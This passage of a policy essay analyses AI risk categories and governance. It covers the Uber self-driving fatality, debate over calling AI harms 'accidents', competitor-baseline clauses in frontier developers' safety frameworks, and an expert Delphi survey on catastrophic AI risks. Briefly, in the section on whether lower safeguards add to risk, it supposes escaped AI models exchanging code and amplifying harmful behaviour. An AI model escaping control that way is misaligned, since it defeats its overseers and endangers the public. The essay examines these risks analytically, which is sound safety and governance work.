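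The operator was supposed to watch the road, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond in time. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

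| | Failings | Rules in force at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Looked down toward her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads | State law required drivers to take due care and banned watching video at the wheel, and Uber banned phone use |
| Uber | Had no safety division or formal safety plan, seldom checked footage of its operators, and had cut the crew from two to one | No federal safety standard for self-driving systems, and no special Arizona safety rules for tests with an operator on board |
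| Arizona | Did not review companies' safety plans before they tested on public roads | Federal policy offered only guidance |

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their account of the crash nine months before the NTSB adopted its final report. They wrote that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because oversensitive braking might make the car look bad beside its competitors. They added that the engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to the self-driving unit.

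The final report supports part of this. The system detected the pedestrian in time, and concern about false alarms led Uber to delay braking. But Uber had switched off a second system, Volvo's own emergency brake, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. The NTSB's findings do not mention the competitors or the chief executive. The pressure may well have existed anyway. Uber told investigators that using one operator per car allowed it to increase the number of test cars, which would be consistent with being in a hurry.

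Zwetsloot and Dafoe also treated the early diagnosis of a "brittle" vision system in the car as superseded by later investigations. The final report gives that diagnosis more support. In Uber's simulation, newer software recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. Volvo simulated its emergency brake with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved, and the car avoided her in 17.

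Better software, Volvo's brake or an attentive operator would each probably have saved the pedestrian. The crash therefore passes the single-agent test and counts as an accident, whatever pressures lay behind it. But a different operator might also have been distracted. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems and become less attentive as the systems become more reliable. Uber's rare checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Removing one person does not solve the problem of distracted operators, just as it does not solve the problem of interchangeable attackers that worries Bostrom.

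Competition does not fully explain the decision to use a single operator. GM's subsidiary Cruise was also testing self-driving cars at the time, and according to Fortune (2019), it put two operators in each car. At least one rival therefore paid for a second operator without a federal rule requiring it.

### Negligence and the word "accident"

David Krueger, who wrote the post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, would presumably object to calling such a crash an accident. He complained that the word excuses careless developers, and several people replied that it excuses nobody. John Wentworth wrote that in engineering, "accident" usually makes him think of a painfully obvious risk that nobody reduced. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's scheme, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He said "structural"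 sounds more like an excuse to him, because it suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes added that an American presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame.

Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, replied that road safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. But the NTSB calls its document on the Uber crash an accident report, and in it criticizes the operator, the company and the state. The agency describes what went wrong without assigning legal fault or blame. This seems a good model for a risk classification, where "accident" can mean that nobody wanted the harm, and responsibility can be treated as a separate question. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a primer that Krueger himself recommends, defines accident risk in a similarly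 neutral way.

Krueger accepted that Shah had a good point, but worried that people who blame developers may conclude that developers simply need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less so. He also clarified that he mainly objects to treating accidents and misuse as the only two options. This is a better argument than his one about the word "accident", and the launch game supports it. When the risk is known to be 20 percent, neither developer is confused or malicious, and telling them to take more care would change nothing. Krueger denies that a known side effect can be an accident, whereas Byrnes would use the word for anything the designers never wanted, so they would disagree about whether the 1 percent version of Castle Bravissimo is an accident. But both could agree that it results from poor coordination.

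Seb Farquhar suggested that Krueger means negligent but unintended harm, a category between accident and misuse. Anyone using this category has to be able to recognize negligence. Rob Bensinger doubted that researchers would recognize it in themselves, because someone who hears about "recklessness risk" may not feel reckless at work and so assume the warning is for others. The commenter Dagon thought the line between accidental and negligent harm is "always a bit political".

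Feelings are a poor guide to whether an accident was negligent, because negligence means taking less care than some standard requires. Legislatures, regulators, courts and professional bodies set such standards, so the line between an unlucky accident and a negligent one depends on these institutions.

Arizona clearly required the operator to take due care and not watch videos while driving, but it set almost no standard for the company. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, but in a self-driving test car it is often unclear whether the vehicle or the driver is in control. Federal officials had invited companies to submit safety reports but did not evaluate them. By late 2019, only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California.

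Whether Uber was negligent in removing the second operator therefore depends on the standard. The decision broke no Arizona rule, but it fell short of Cruise's practice. In July 2018, partly in response to the crash, Pennsylvania issued guidance that tests above 25 miles per hour should have either a second operator or enhanced training. The speed limit on the road in Tempe was 45. Under Pennsylvania's guidance, the decision that Arizona allowed might have been a breach, even with the same car and crew. A court can also find a company negligent when it has broken no rule, but the court then sets the standard after somebody has been hurt.

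Races make it harder to set a standard, because lawyers and regulators often look to what others in the industry do. In the launch game with a 20 percent risk, any self-interested developer would launch, so neither developer would be negligent if the standard were ordinary practice, but both would be if it were what they would do under a binding agreement. Safety policies that let a company respond to its rivals raise the same difficulty. A large enough disaster would also leave no court to correct the standard afterward, so someone has to set and enforce it before the launch.

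### Slight damage by billions of people

Krueger compares most of the risk of human extinction from AI to climate change. The comparison partly fits, because most people who cause climate change are neither malicious nor mistaken about what they are doing. But in Bostrom's terms, a race between a few developers, any one of which could cause the disaster, is a Type-2a vulnerability, while climate change, to which billions of people contribute slightly, resembles Type-2b.

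Bostrom illustrates Type-2b with an imaginary action that almost anyone could take. It saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their annual income, but if half the world's population takes it, civilization is devastated. Few people will take it if *X* is zero, but more will as *X* rises. Bostrom thinks that a value below 1 percent, or less than $200 for someone who earns $20,000 a year, might be enough to get half of humanity to take it.

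His evidence is how little most people give to global charity, though he admits that this may mislead, because people may sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a disaster than to help strangers. He still expects little from appeals to conscience. If people became more altruistic, so that it took a gain of 2 percent of income instead of 1 percent to tempt half the population to contribute to a disaster, this would prevent devastation only where the actual gain fell between those two figures.

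In a world of eight billion people, devastation would require four billion participants, so one person's restraint would make practically no difference. The single-agent test fails more clearly here than anywhere else in Bostrom's typology. No participant is an attacker whom the police could usefully remove, and nobody has made an engineering mistake.

Policing damaging behavior such as pollution can nevertheless be much less thorough than policing a lone attacker with a pathogen. Suppose the behavior saves people 1 percent of their income, and the state fines offenders 5 percent but catches only one in four. The average offender then pays 1.25 percent, which is more than the behavior saves. The same catch rate would be almost useless against pathogen attackers. Bostrom notes that states can punish polluters after the fact, because dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, and can tolerate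 a few who escape. States would need more intensive surveillance only if the damaging behavior were very hard to observe.

Persuading states to impose the fine is harder. A small country that imposed it alone would make its citizens about 1 percent poorer and hardly reduce the damage, so its government would face much the same temptation as each citizen.

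## Company risk assessments that use competitors as the baseline

An AI developer faces much the same temptation as the small country that could fine its own polluters. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, the developer's own safeguards cost as much as before but may protect the world less. Several companies have reserved the right to lower their safeguards in that case. They justify this with *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline.

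Marginal risk is often easier to measure than total (absolute) risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that total risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. A tester who cannot estimate the chance of a biological attack can still find out whether novices get further on a laboratory task with a model than without it.

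An estimate of a model's marginal risk depends on what testers compare the model with: unaided people, the technology of an earlier year, the company's own previous model, or whatever competitors have already released. The 2025 study *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides these baselines into two types. "Pre-AI" baselines exclude modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023, while "post-AI" baselines include the most risk-enabling models already available. The study reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

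The choice of baseline can be decisive when companies release models in quick succession. Suppose five companies each release a model in turn, and each model increases the existing risk by 10 percent.

| Model | Risk after release (100 at the start) | Rise over the previous situation | Rise over the original situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| Third | 133 | 10% | 33% |
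| Fourth | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | 161 | 10% | 61% |

If every company followed a rule to add no more than 15 percent, all five models would pass when each was compared with the situation just before its release, but only the first would pass when compared with the original situation. A stricter limit might not help, because companies could release smaller improvements more often. Twenty models that each added about 2.4 percent would produce the same total.

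Both columns of percentages are correct, but they suit different decisions. If four models are already on the market and nobody can recall them, the fifth company controls only the last step. A government that could restrain all five companies needs the 61 percent figure. The post-AI baseline therefore includes the governance assumption that nobody will restrain the other companies.

### Competitor clauses in three safety frameworks

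By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, documents describing how they test models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards they apply. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, refer explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause. It lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability (the framework's two danger levels) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the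 other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

A less conspicuous passage in the same framework also refers to competitors. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how other developers protect their models. This passage does not require rigorous confirmation or a public announcement. OpenAI may intend those stricter conditions to apply here too, but as written, a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a routine decision without anyone outside the company knowing.

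OpenAI uses a different baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous. A model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This baseline predates modern AI, so a rival's model cannot change the classification. However, the framework lets OpenAI take rivals' models into account when it sets safeguards.

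OpenAI may soon replace these clauses. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to rate the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Williams and colleagues note that this version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception to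 cover cases where any developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It said it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to address this problem. The version effective from July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals in one column and what it recommends for the whole industry in another. It states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

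The two columns differ more for greater dangers. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard on its own. For models that could automate AI research, the industry-wide standard is a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own column lists ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, and tests of its models' behavior, but does not guarantee that level of safety.

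Anthropic can still use competitors as a baseline to justify going ahead when the risk across the industry is high. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Anthropic also commits to disclosing when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. In the example of the five models, Anthropic would disclose the 61 percent as well as the 10 percent.

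An appendix describes how competitors' conduct changes what Anthropic must do about "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The appendix does not cover the case in the last row of this table.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes its lead is significant |
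| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor has such a model without strong safety measures, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would strongly consider a pause |

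Even if Anthropic's model were identical in every row of the table, the company would have to delay it in some rows and not in others, depending on what other companies do.

This may already matter in practice. In a filing of November 10, 2026, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The first row also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so whether the company must delay its next model could depend on how close it thinks its rivals are.

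Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a narrower clause about security against model theft. According to Williams and colleagues, it allows lower security for a model with much the same capabilities as less well-protected models that the public can already use. An earlier version suggested that the company's adoption of its safety protocols in general might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but Google DeepMind removed that line. The company still holds that its security recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them".

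Of the three companies, only Anthropic clearly separates what it will do alone from what it would do if its rivals were equally careful. OpenAI has one set of requirements and a procedure for relaxing them. In the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote, Google DeepMind says that some measures lose much of their value unless everyone adopts them, but it does not divide its plans in this way. Anthropic's separation makes its governance baseline easier to see, and also shows that the company no longer promises to take the safer set of measures by itself.

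Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models protect them against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Companies or states inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. A binding agreement could therefore make some security measures unnecessary, while making it possible to insist on longer delays.

### Whether lower safeguards would add to the risk

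OpenAI and Anthropic have both defended their clauses by arguing that matching a careless rival would add little to the total risk. For misuse, whether that is true depends on which company's model attackers use. Suppose 100 people seek a model's help with an attack. A careful company's safeguards stop 90 percent of the people who use its model, while a careless rival's stop 50 percent. The careful company then relaxes its safeguards to stop 60 percent, which would still be "more protective" than the rival's.

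| What the attackers do | Attackers who get help before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All use the careless rival's model | 50 | 50 |
| Half use each model | 30 | 45 |
| All try both models, with independent chances | 55 | 70 |

The defense works in the first row, where the careful company's safeguards were protecting nobody. For that to be true, attackers must know which model is easier to exploit and be able to switch to it, and Williams and colleagues doubt that this is always the case. An attacker may just use the best-known model, or lack the computers needed to run an open-weight one. The last row assumes only that a second model gives an attacker a second chance. The result could be worse if the models have different strengths and an attacker can combine them.

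Accidents are even harder to fit into the argument, because they happen to people who are already using the model. If a company has ten million users and lets the rate of seriously harmful health advice rise from one user in a million to five, 50 people come to harm instead of 10. The additional 40 come to harm even if a rival's record is equally bad. Loss of control is similar, at least if the risks are independent. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model carries a 1 percent chance of such an event, adding a second with the same chance could double the probability. They add that escaped models might exchange code or strengthen one another's harmful behavior.

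A company that uses a rival as its baseline has to know what the rival has built, and it may overestimate the rival's capabilities, underestimate the rival's safeguards, or both. Either mistake makes it easier for the company to justify relaxing its own safeguards. Some safeguards are secret, and outsiders cannot always detect them by using the model. Companies also have a commercial interest in believing that their competitors are careless.

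Even a company's own models are difficult to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without being sure the model needed them. The evaluation organization METR later had access to extensive private data when it examined Anthropic's assessment of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a company and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about this, a competitor that relies on published test results will often have to guess.

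OpenAI's clause handles this uncertainty better than Anthropic's policy in one respect. The clause requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" that a rival is careless before relaxing its own safeguards. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, but it can argue from marginal risk once it has described what it knows. When the evidence is poor, OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards, while Anthropic can proceed. Anthropic does require more disclosure and, when the argument is important to the decision, approval from people outside management.

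### The excuse that somebody else will do it

When a company counts only the risk it adds to that of its competitors, their recklessness can make its own launch look safer. Suppose ten developers each launch a system with an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The first launch raises the total risk by 20 percentage points. The second raises it by 16, because in one case out of five the catastrophe would have happened anyway. The tenth raises it by only 2.7.

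A company that refused to add more than 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe could launch only after seven others had, when the risk had already reached 79 percent. With all ten systems running, the risk would be 89 percent, and each developer could truthfully say that withdrawing its own system would reduce it by less than 3 points. An agreement that kept all ten from launching would remove the entire 89 percent risk.

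Marginal risk measured against competitors is, in effect, a quantitative version of the single-agent test, since it measures how much risk would fall if one company changed its behavior. A low figure can mean that the company's model is nearly harmless, or that so many other dangerous models exist that one more makes little difference. In the second case, the low figure is a sign of a coordination failure. A regulator who saw only the marginal figure could not tell which case applied.

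Meta's February 2025 framework takes the comparison furthest. A model reaches the framework's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two companies had released models that could each enable the same attack, neither would qualify, because the attacker could use the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, and Meta may well apply it less literally.

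Courts have heard a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, since the other four took none. Some legal systems would still hold every mine liable. The same reasoning could apply to AI companies. A company that recognized a danger and later weakened its safeguards would find it especially hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

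In note 34 of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom mentions the thought that "somebody else will" do it. Even when true, this can be a poor excuse because it leaves out timing. A company that holds back can do some good even if a rival releases the same capability six months later, because defenders gain time to prepare.

The best argument for the clauses is that a company that pauses can lose its position in the industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The developer that waits alone in the launch game is in a similar position.

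That case is much weaker for ordinary safeguards. A filter that refuses to help with pathogens costs money and annoys some legitimate users, but a company can usually run one and still compete. Anthropic seems to accept this difference, since it plans to maintain its protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. A company that cited competition as a reason to remove such a filter would need to show how much the filter was hurting its business.

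Other industries use comparative standards too, though rarely in this way. European transport regulation includes the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That standard tends to rise as technology improves, whereas one tied to the most careless competitor can fall. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They see a parallel in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several others already study it, but those laboratories operate under strict oversight.

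Conditions tied to competitors can also encourage caution. Anthropic's commitment to match its rivals if they are all careful gives each rival some assurance that it won't lose by being careful. In the launch game, this assurance would be enough at the highest risks, but at lower risks someone would have to enforce the promise.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A company can do the first two alone. For the third, Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Until such bodies have that authority, no one is responsible for the combined risk in the five-model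 example, because each company answers only for its own 10 percent.

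## Expert estimates of the same risks under two governance scenarios

Researchers can ask experts to estimate the same risk twice, once under existing practices and once under better ones. This measures how much the whole industry would benefit from better governance more directly than comparing one company with its rivals, which reveals little about that benefit. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT database that combines 74 earlier classifications.

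The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. In September 2025, the experts gave their first estimates and could explain them in writing. In October and November, they saw the group's answers, read the comments and could revise their estimates. The anonymity makes it harder for a famous colleague to sway the group, and the comments help people notice when they have understood a question differently. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

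For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Twenty points on "catastrophic" meant a 20 percent chance of harm at that level by 2030. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems.

### What counted as a catastrophe

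The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or a comparable harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy. The scale covered ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts to use the highest level that applied if several kinds were possible, so a financial loss could be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

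Bostrom's threshold is about 1,200 times as high as this one for deaths and more than 500 times as high for economic losses. The choice of threshold greatly affects the estimates. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for 2030. The survey's much higher figures are therefore not estimates of the likelihood of devastation as Bostrom defines it.

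Losses can also reach $100 billion gradually. One expert wrote that AI-assisted financial scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to more than $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing overall. Stopping any one scammer or employer would barely reduce these losses, whereas a single attacker could cause a catastrophe with a pathogen.

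### What the experts had to imagine

In the business-as-usual scenario, organizations and governments carry on as before, without new measures aimed specifically at the risks from AI. In the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they worried that something more specific, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the experts on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear.

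The paper acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies, and the written comments suggest that many did. One expert's list of mitigations for dangerous capabilities included compulsory tests before release and controls on computing power. Another, commenting on power centralization, assumed that mitigations would "target safety, not competition", and expected little from antitrust law within five years. A third objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear engineers do not economize on safety.

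An expert on misalignment attributed much of the reduction in risk to slower AI progress. That is a reasonable reading of the scenario, but it means the survey does not isolate the effect of governance, which would require holding the technology fixed. Companies' efforts could also include better engineering. The difference between the two estimates may therefore combine the effects of stricter rules, safer systems and less capable AI, probably in proportions that varied by expert.

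The wording also doesn't specify whether governments act together, so experts could have followed the instructions while picturing either a single government acting alone or a treaty. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities, the world might still be at risk from countries that do not.

The two scenarios also cover only a small part of the range of possible governance. Pragmatic, cost-effective efforts fall far short of the near-perfect prevention Bostrom has in mind, and neither scenario describes institutions weaker than those of 2025. A 12 percent risk after pragmatic efforts does not show how much risk would remain after drastic ones.

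### Which risks fell most

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent. The estimates were 12 percent each for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11 percent each for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks remained above 5 percent.

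"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or ordinary failure. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only harm from people who use AI as a weapon. The table's last column shows the fall in risk as a share of the original risk.

| Risk | Kind | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
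| Dangerous capabilities | Mixed | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Misuse | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | Structural | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | Malfunction | About 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | Structural | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts expected better governance to help a great deal with races between developers and considerably less with the concentration of power. Both are structural risks, and they have the largest and smallest shares removed, with misuse and malfunction close together in between. Environmental harm and inequality, which also stayed above 10 percent, are broadly structural too. The estimates therefore don't show that better governance helps most, or least, with structural risks in general.

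The scenario itself may be part of the reason. Competitive dynamics is the risk that developers or states release unsafe systems because they are racing one another. If organizations and governments all try to reduce risks, the race has already eased. In the launch game, this would be like assuming that both developers wait, when the difficulty was that neither could rely on the other to do so. The scenario makes no such assumption about cyberattackers, whose motives it leaves unchanged.

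"Cost-effective" is ambiguous in the same way. Waiting can be cost-effective for two developers together but ruinous for one that waits alone. An expert who considered each company's costs separately should have expected the race to continue much as before. Estimates fell sharply on average, which suggests that most experts did not read the phrase this way or thought coordination would be easy. One wrote that "a little bit of coordination" would be enough, such as through a jointly owned insurance company in which developers policed one another, but was less certain about races between countries.

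Power centralization differs from the other risks because the organizations that would have to reduce it may benefit from it. One expert said that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

The ranking of risks also changed. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity under business as usual, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, but with mitigations at least six other risks had a higher chance of catastrophe. A government that ranked risks by size might therefore put competitive dynamics near the top under business as usual and much lower with mitigations. Dangerous capabilities, along with weapons and cyberattacks, remained among the highest risks in both scenarios.

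Average severity can be misleading. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* numbers the five severity levels from 1 to 5 and weights each by its probability. A risk certain to cause substantial harm, the middle level, scores 3. So does a risk with a 50% chance each of negligible and catastrophic harm, although most people would want to treat the two very differently.

### How much weight the falls can bear

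Mitigations that work equally well on every risk lower the larger risks by more percentage points. If they removed 45 percent of each risk, a risk of 20 percent would fall by 9 points and a risk of 10 percent by only 4.5. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from a belief among the experts that some risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun. Comparing the share of each risk removed corrects for the simplest form of this effect. But the figures with mitigations are rounded, so the small differences between dangerous capabilities, weapons and misalignment are not reliable. The fall in competitive dynamics is too large for rounding to explain.

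The experts may also have applied a similar discount to every risk. Average severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, which is a narrow range for problems as different as fraud and environmental damage. One expert, who had lowered an estimate by about 5 percentage points, wondered how much bias went into choosing such a round number. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, which is clear because the same people answered for both scenarios and the fall was statistically significant for every risk.

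All these percentages are beliefs rather than frequencies, since nobody has data on catastrophes from many five-year periods with AI like this. For dangerous capabilities under business as usual, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average opinion of such experts runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. Asking a thousand more of them would narrow the interval, but the average could still be far from the truth.

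Saeri and colleagues give several reasons to suspect that the experts' probability estimates are too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer such a survey, and each expert rated the risks they had chosen to work on. These biases could affect both scenarios similarly, so the comparison may be more reliable than either figure alone, though less so if experts tend to overestimate what policy can achieve.

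The risks can't simply be added together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 risks of 10 percent each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent, because 0.9^18 is about 0.15. If all 18 estimates referred to the same few disasters, it could be as low as 10 percent.

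### Governance failure as one of the 24 risks

Overlap is hard to avoid because the list includes "governance failure", meaning regulation and oversight that do not keep pace with AI and so cannot manage its risks. The experts gave it about a 14 percent chance of leading to catastrophe under business as usual, and between 5 and 10 percent with mitigations.

The AI survey's risk categories overlap, and the governance scenario partly determines how much harm falls under one of them, governance failure. If a company rushes out a model that no regulator has checked and a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen, an expert could count the deaths under weapons, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics or governance failure. The same problem would arise in a survey that asked about deaths from kitchen fires, electrical fires and "fires that the brigade reached too late", with and without a larger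 budget for the brigade. Many deaths in the late group would also belong to one of the other two, and the budget would partly determine how often the brigade was late.

One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 percent, nearly three times the average of 14 percent, because it is "a direct cause of other harms", especially races and unsafe deployment. If those harms are counted, governance failure should be at least as likely to lead to catastrophe as any risk that operates only through it. But an expert who counted only the harm not already listed under other risks could reasonably give a figure close to zero. The average may therefore combine answers to different questions.

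The second scenario adds a complication because experts had to assume that governments are making an effort and then estimate how likely governance is to fail. Governments can try and fail, and the remaining 5 to 10 percent suggests that the experts allowed for that. But "pragmatic mitigations" describes only what institutions attempt, so each expert had to guess how well those attempts would succeed. Experts who estimated the risk from weapons had to make the same guess, but were not required to record it.

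Another expert disagreed that governments are responsible for a risk such as fraud in the way that developers are, saying this would be like holding judges responsible for crimes, since a regulator's job is to make other people deal with the risk. The comparison explains why governance fits awkwardly into a list of hazards. But a judge who lets every fraudster go makes fraud more likely, so it seems right to ask about governance failure somewhere, preferably in a separate question about the baseline.

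The experts considered governments and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the two could fail together instead of making up for each other's weaknesses, because competition can make developers less careful and also tempt them to press for weaker regulation.

### Sizes that changed and labels that did not

The survey cannot show whether better governance would move a risk to another category, because Saeri and colleagues fixed the 24 definitions in advance and the experts could not move risks between them. In the example of the ten attackers, an investigator could reasonably blame society if the police stop nobody and the culprit if they stop almost everybody, but the survey puts a pathogen attack by a person using AI under weapons and cyberattacks in both cases.

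The responsibility ratings are more relevant to the question of categories. The experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5, partly on how far each one "causes or contributes to" the harm, which resembles the single-agent test. However, the score also covered who ought to act and who has the skills to do so, and the experts did not give separate scores for the two scenarios. The list of actors also had no separate category for attackers. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help and a pensioner who believes its bad medical advice are both "AI users", a group the experts considered highly vulnerable and at most moderately responsible.

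A future survey could test the labels directly. It would describe one attack or accident in detail, specify the police, regulators and treaties in each scenario, and keep the AI system the same. Experts would estimate how much the risk would fall if one named person or company behaved differently, and how much if an agreement bound all the rivals.

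## How far institutions in 2026 can catch misuse and enforce safety

The experts in the Delphi survey had to imagine how well institutions would perform. By December 2026, companies and governments had produced some evidence of how well they actually do. Enforcement can work even while Bostrom's default condition holds, because his standard for policing is near-perfection. How well an institution has to perform depends on the harm.

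### Catching people who misuse AI

AI companies now do much of the work of detecting misuse themselves. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). These figures include accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or for using Claude, the company's AI model, from a country where Anthropic does not offer it, and one person can open many accounts. Anthropic also banned some people by mistake. About 398,000 users appealed in the first half of 2026, and the company reversed 42,000 bans.

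The numbers are much smaller for serious misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it chose accounts with enough detail to analyze, so 832 is not a full count of such bans.

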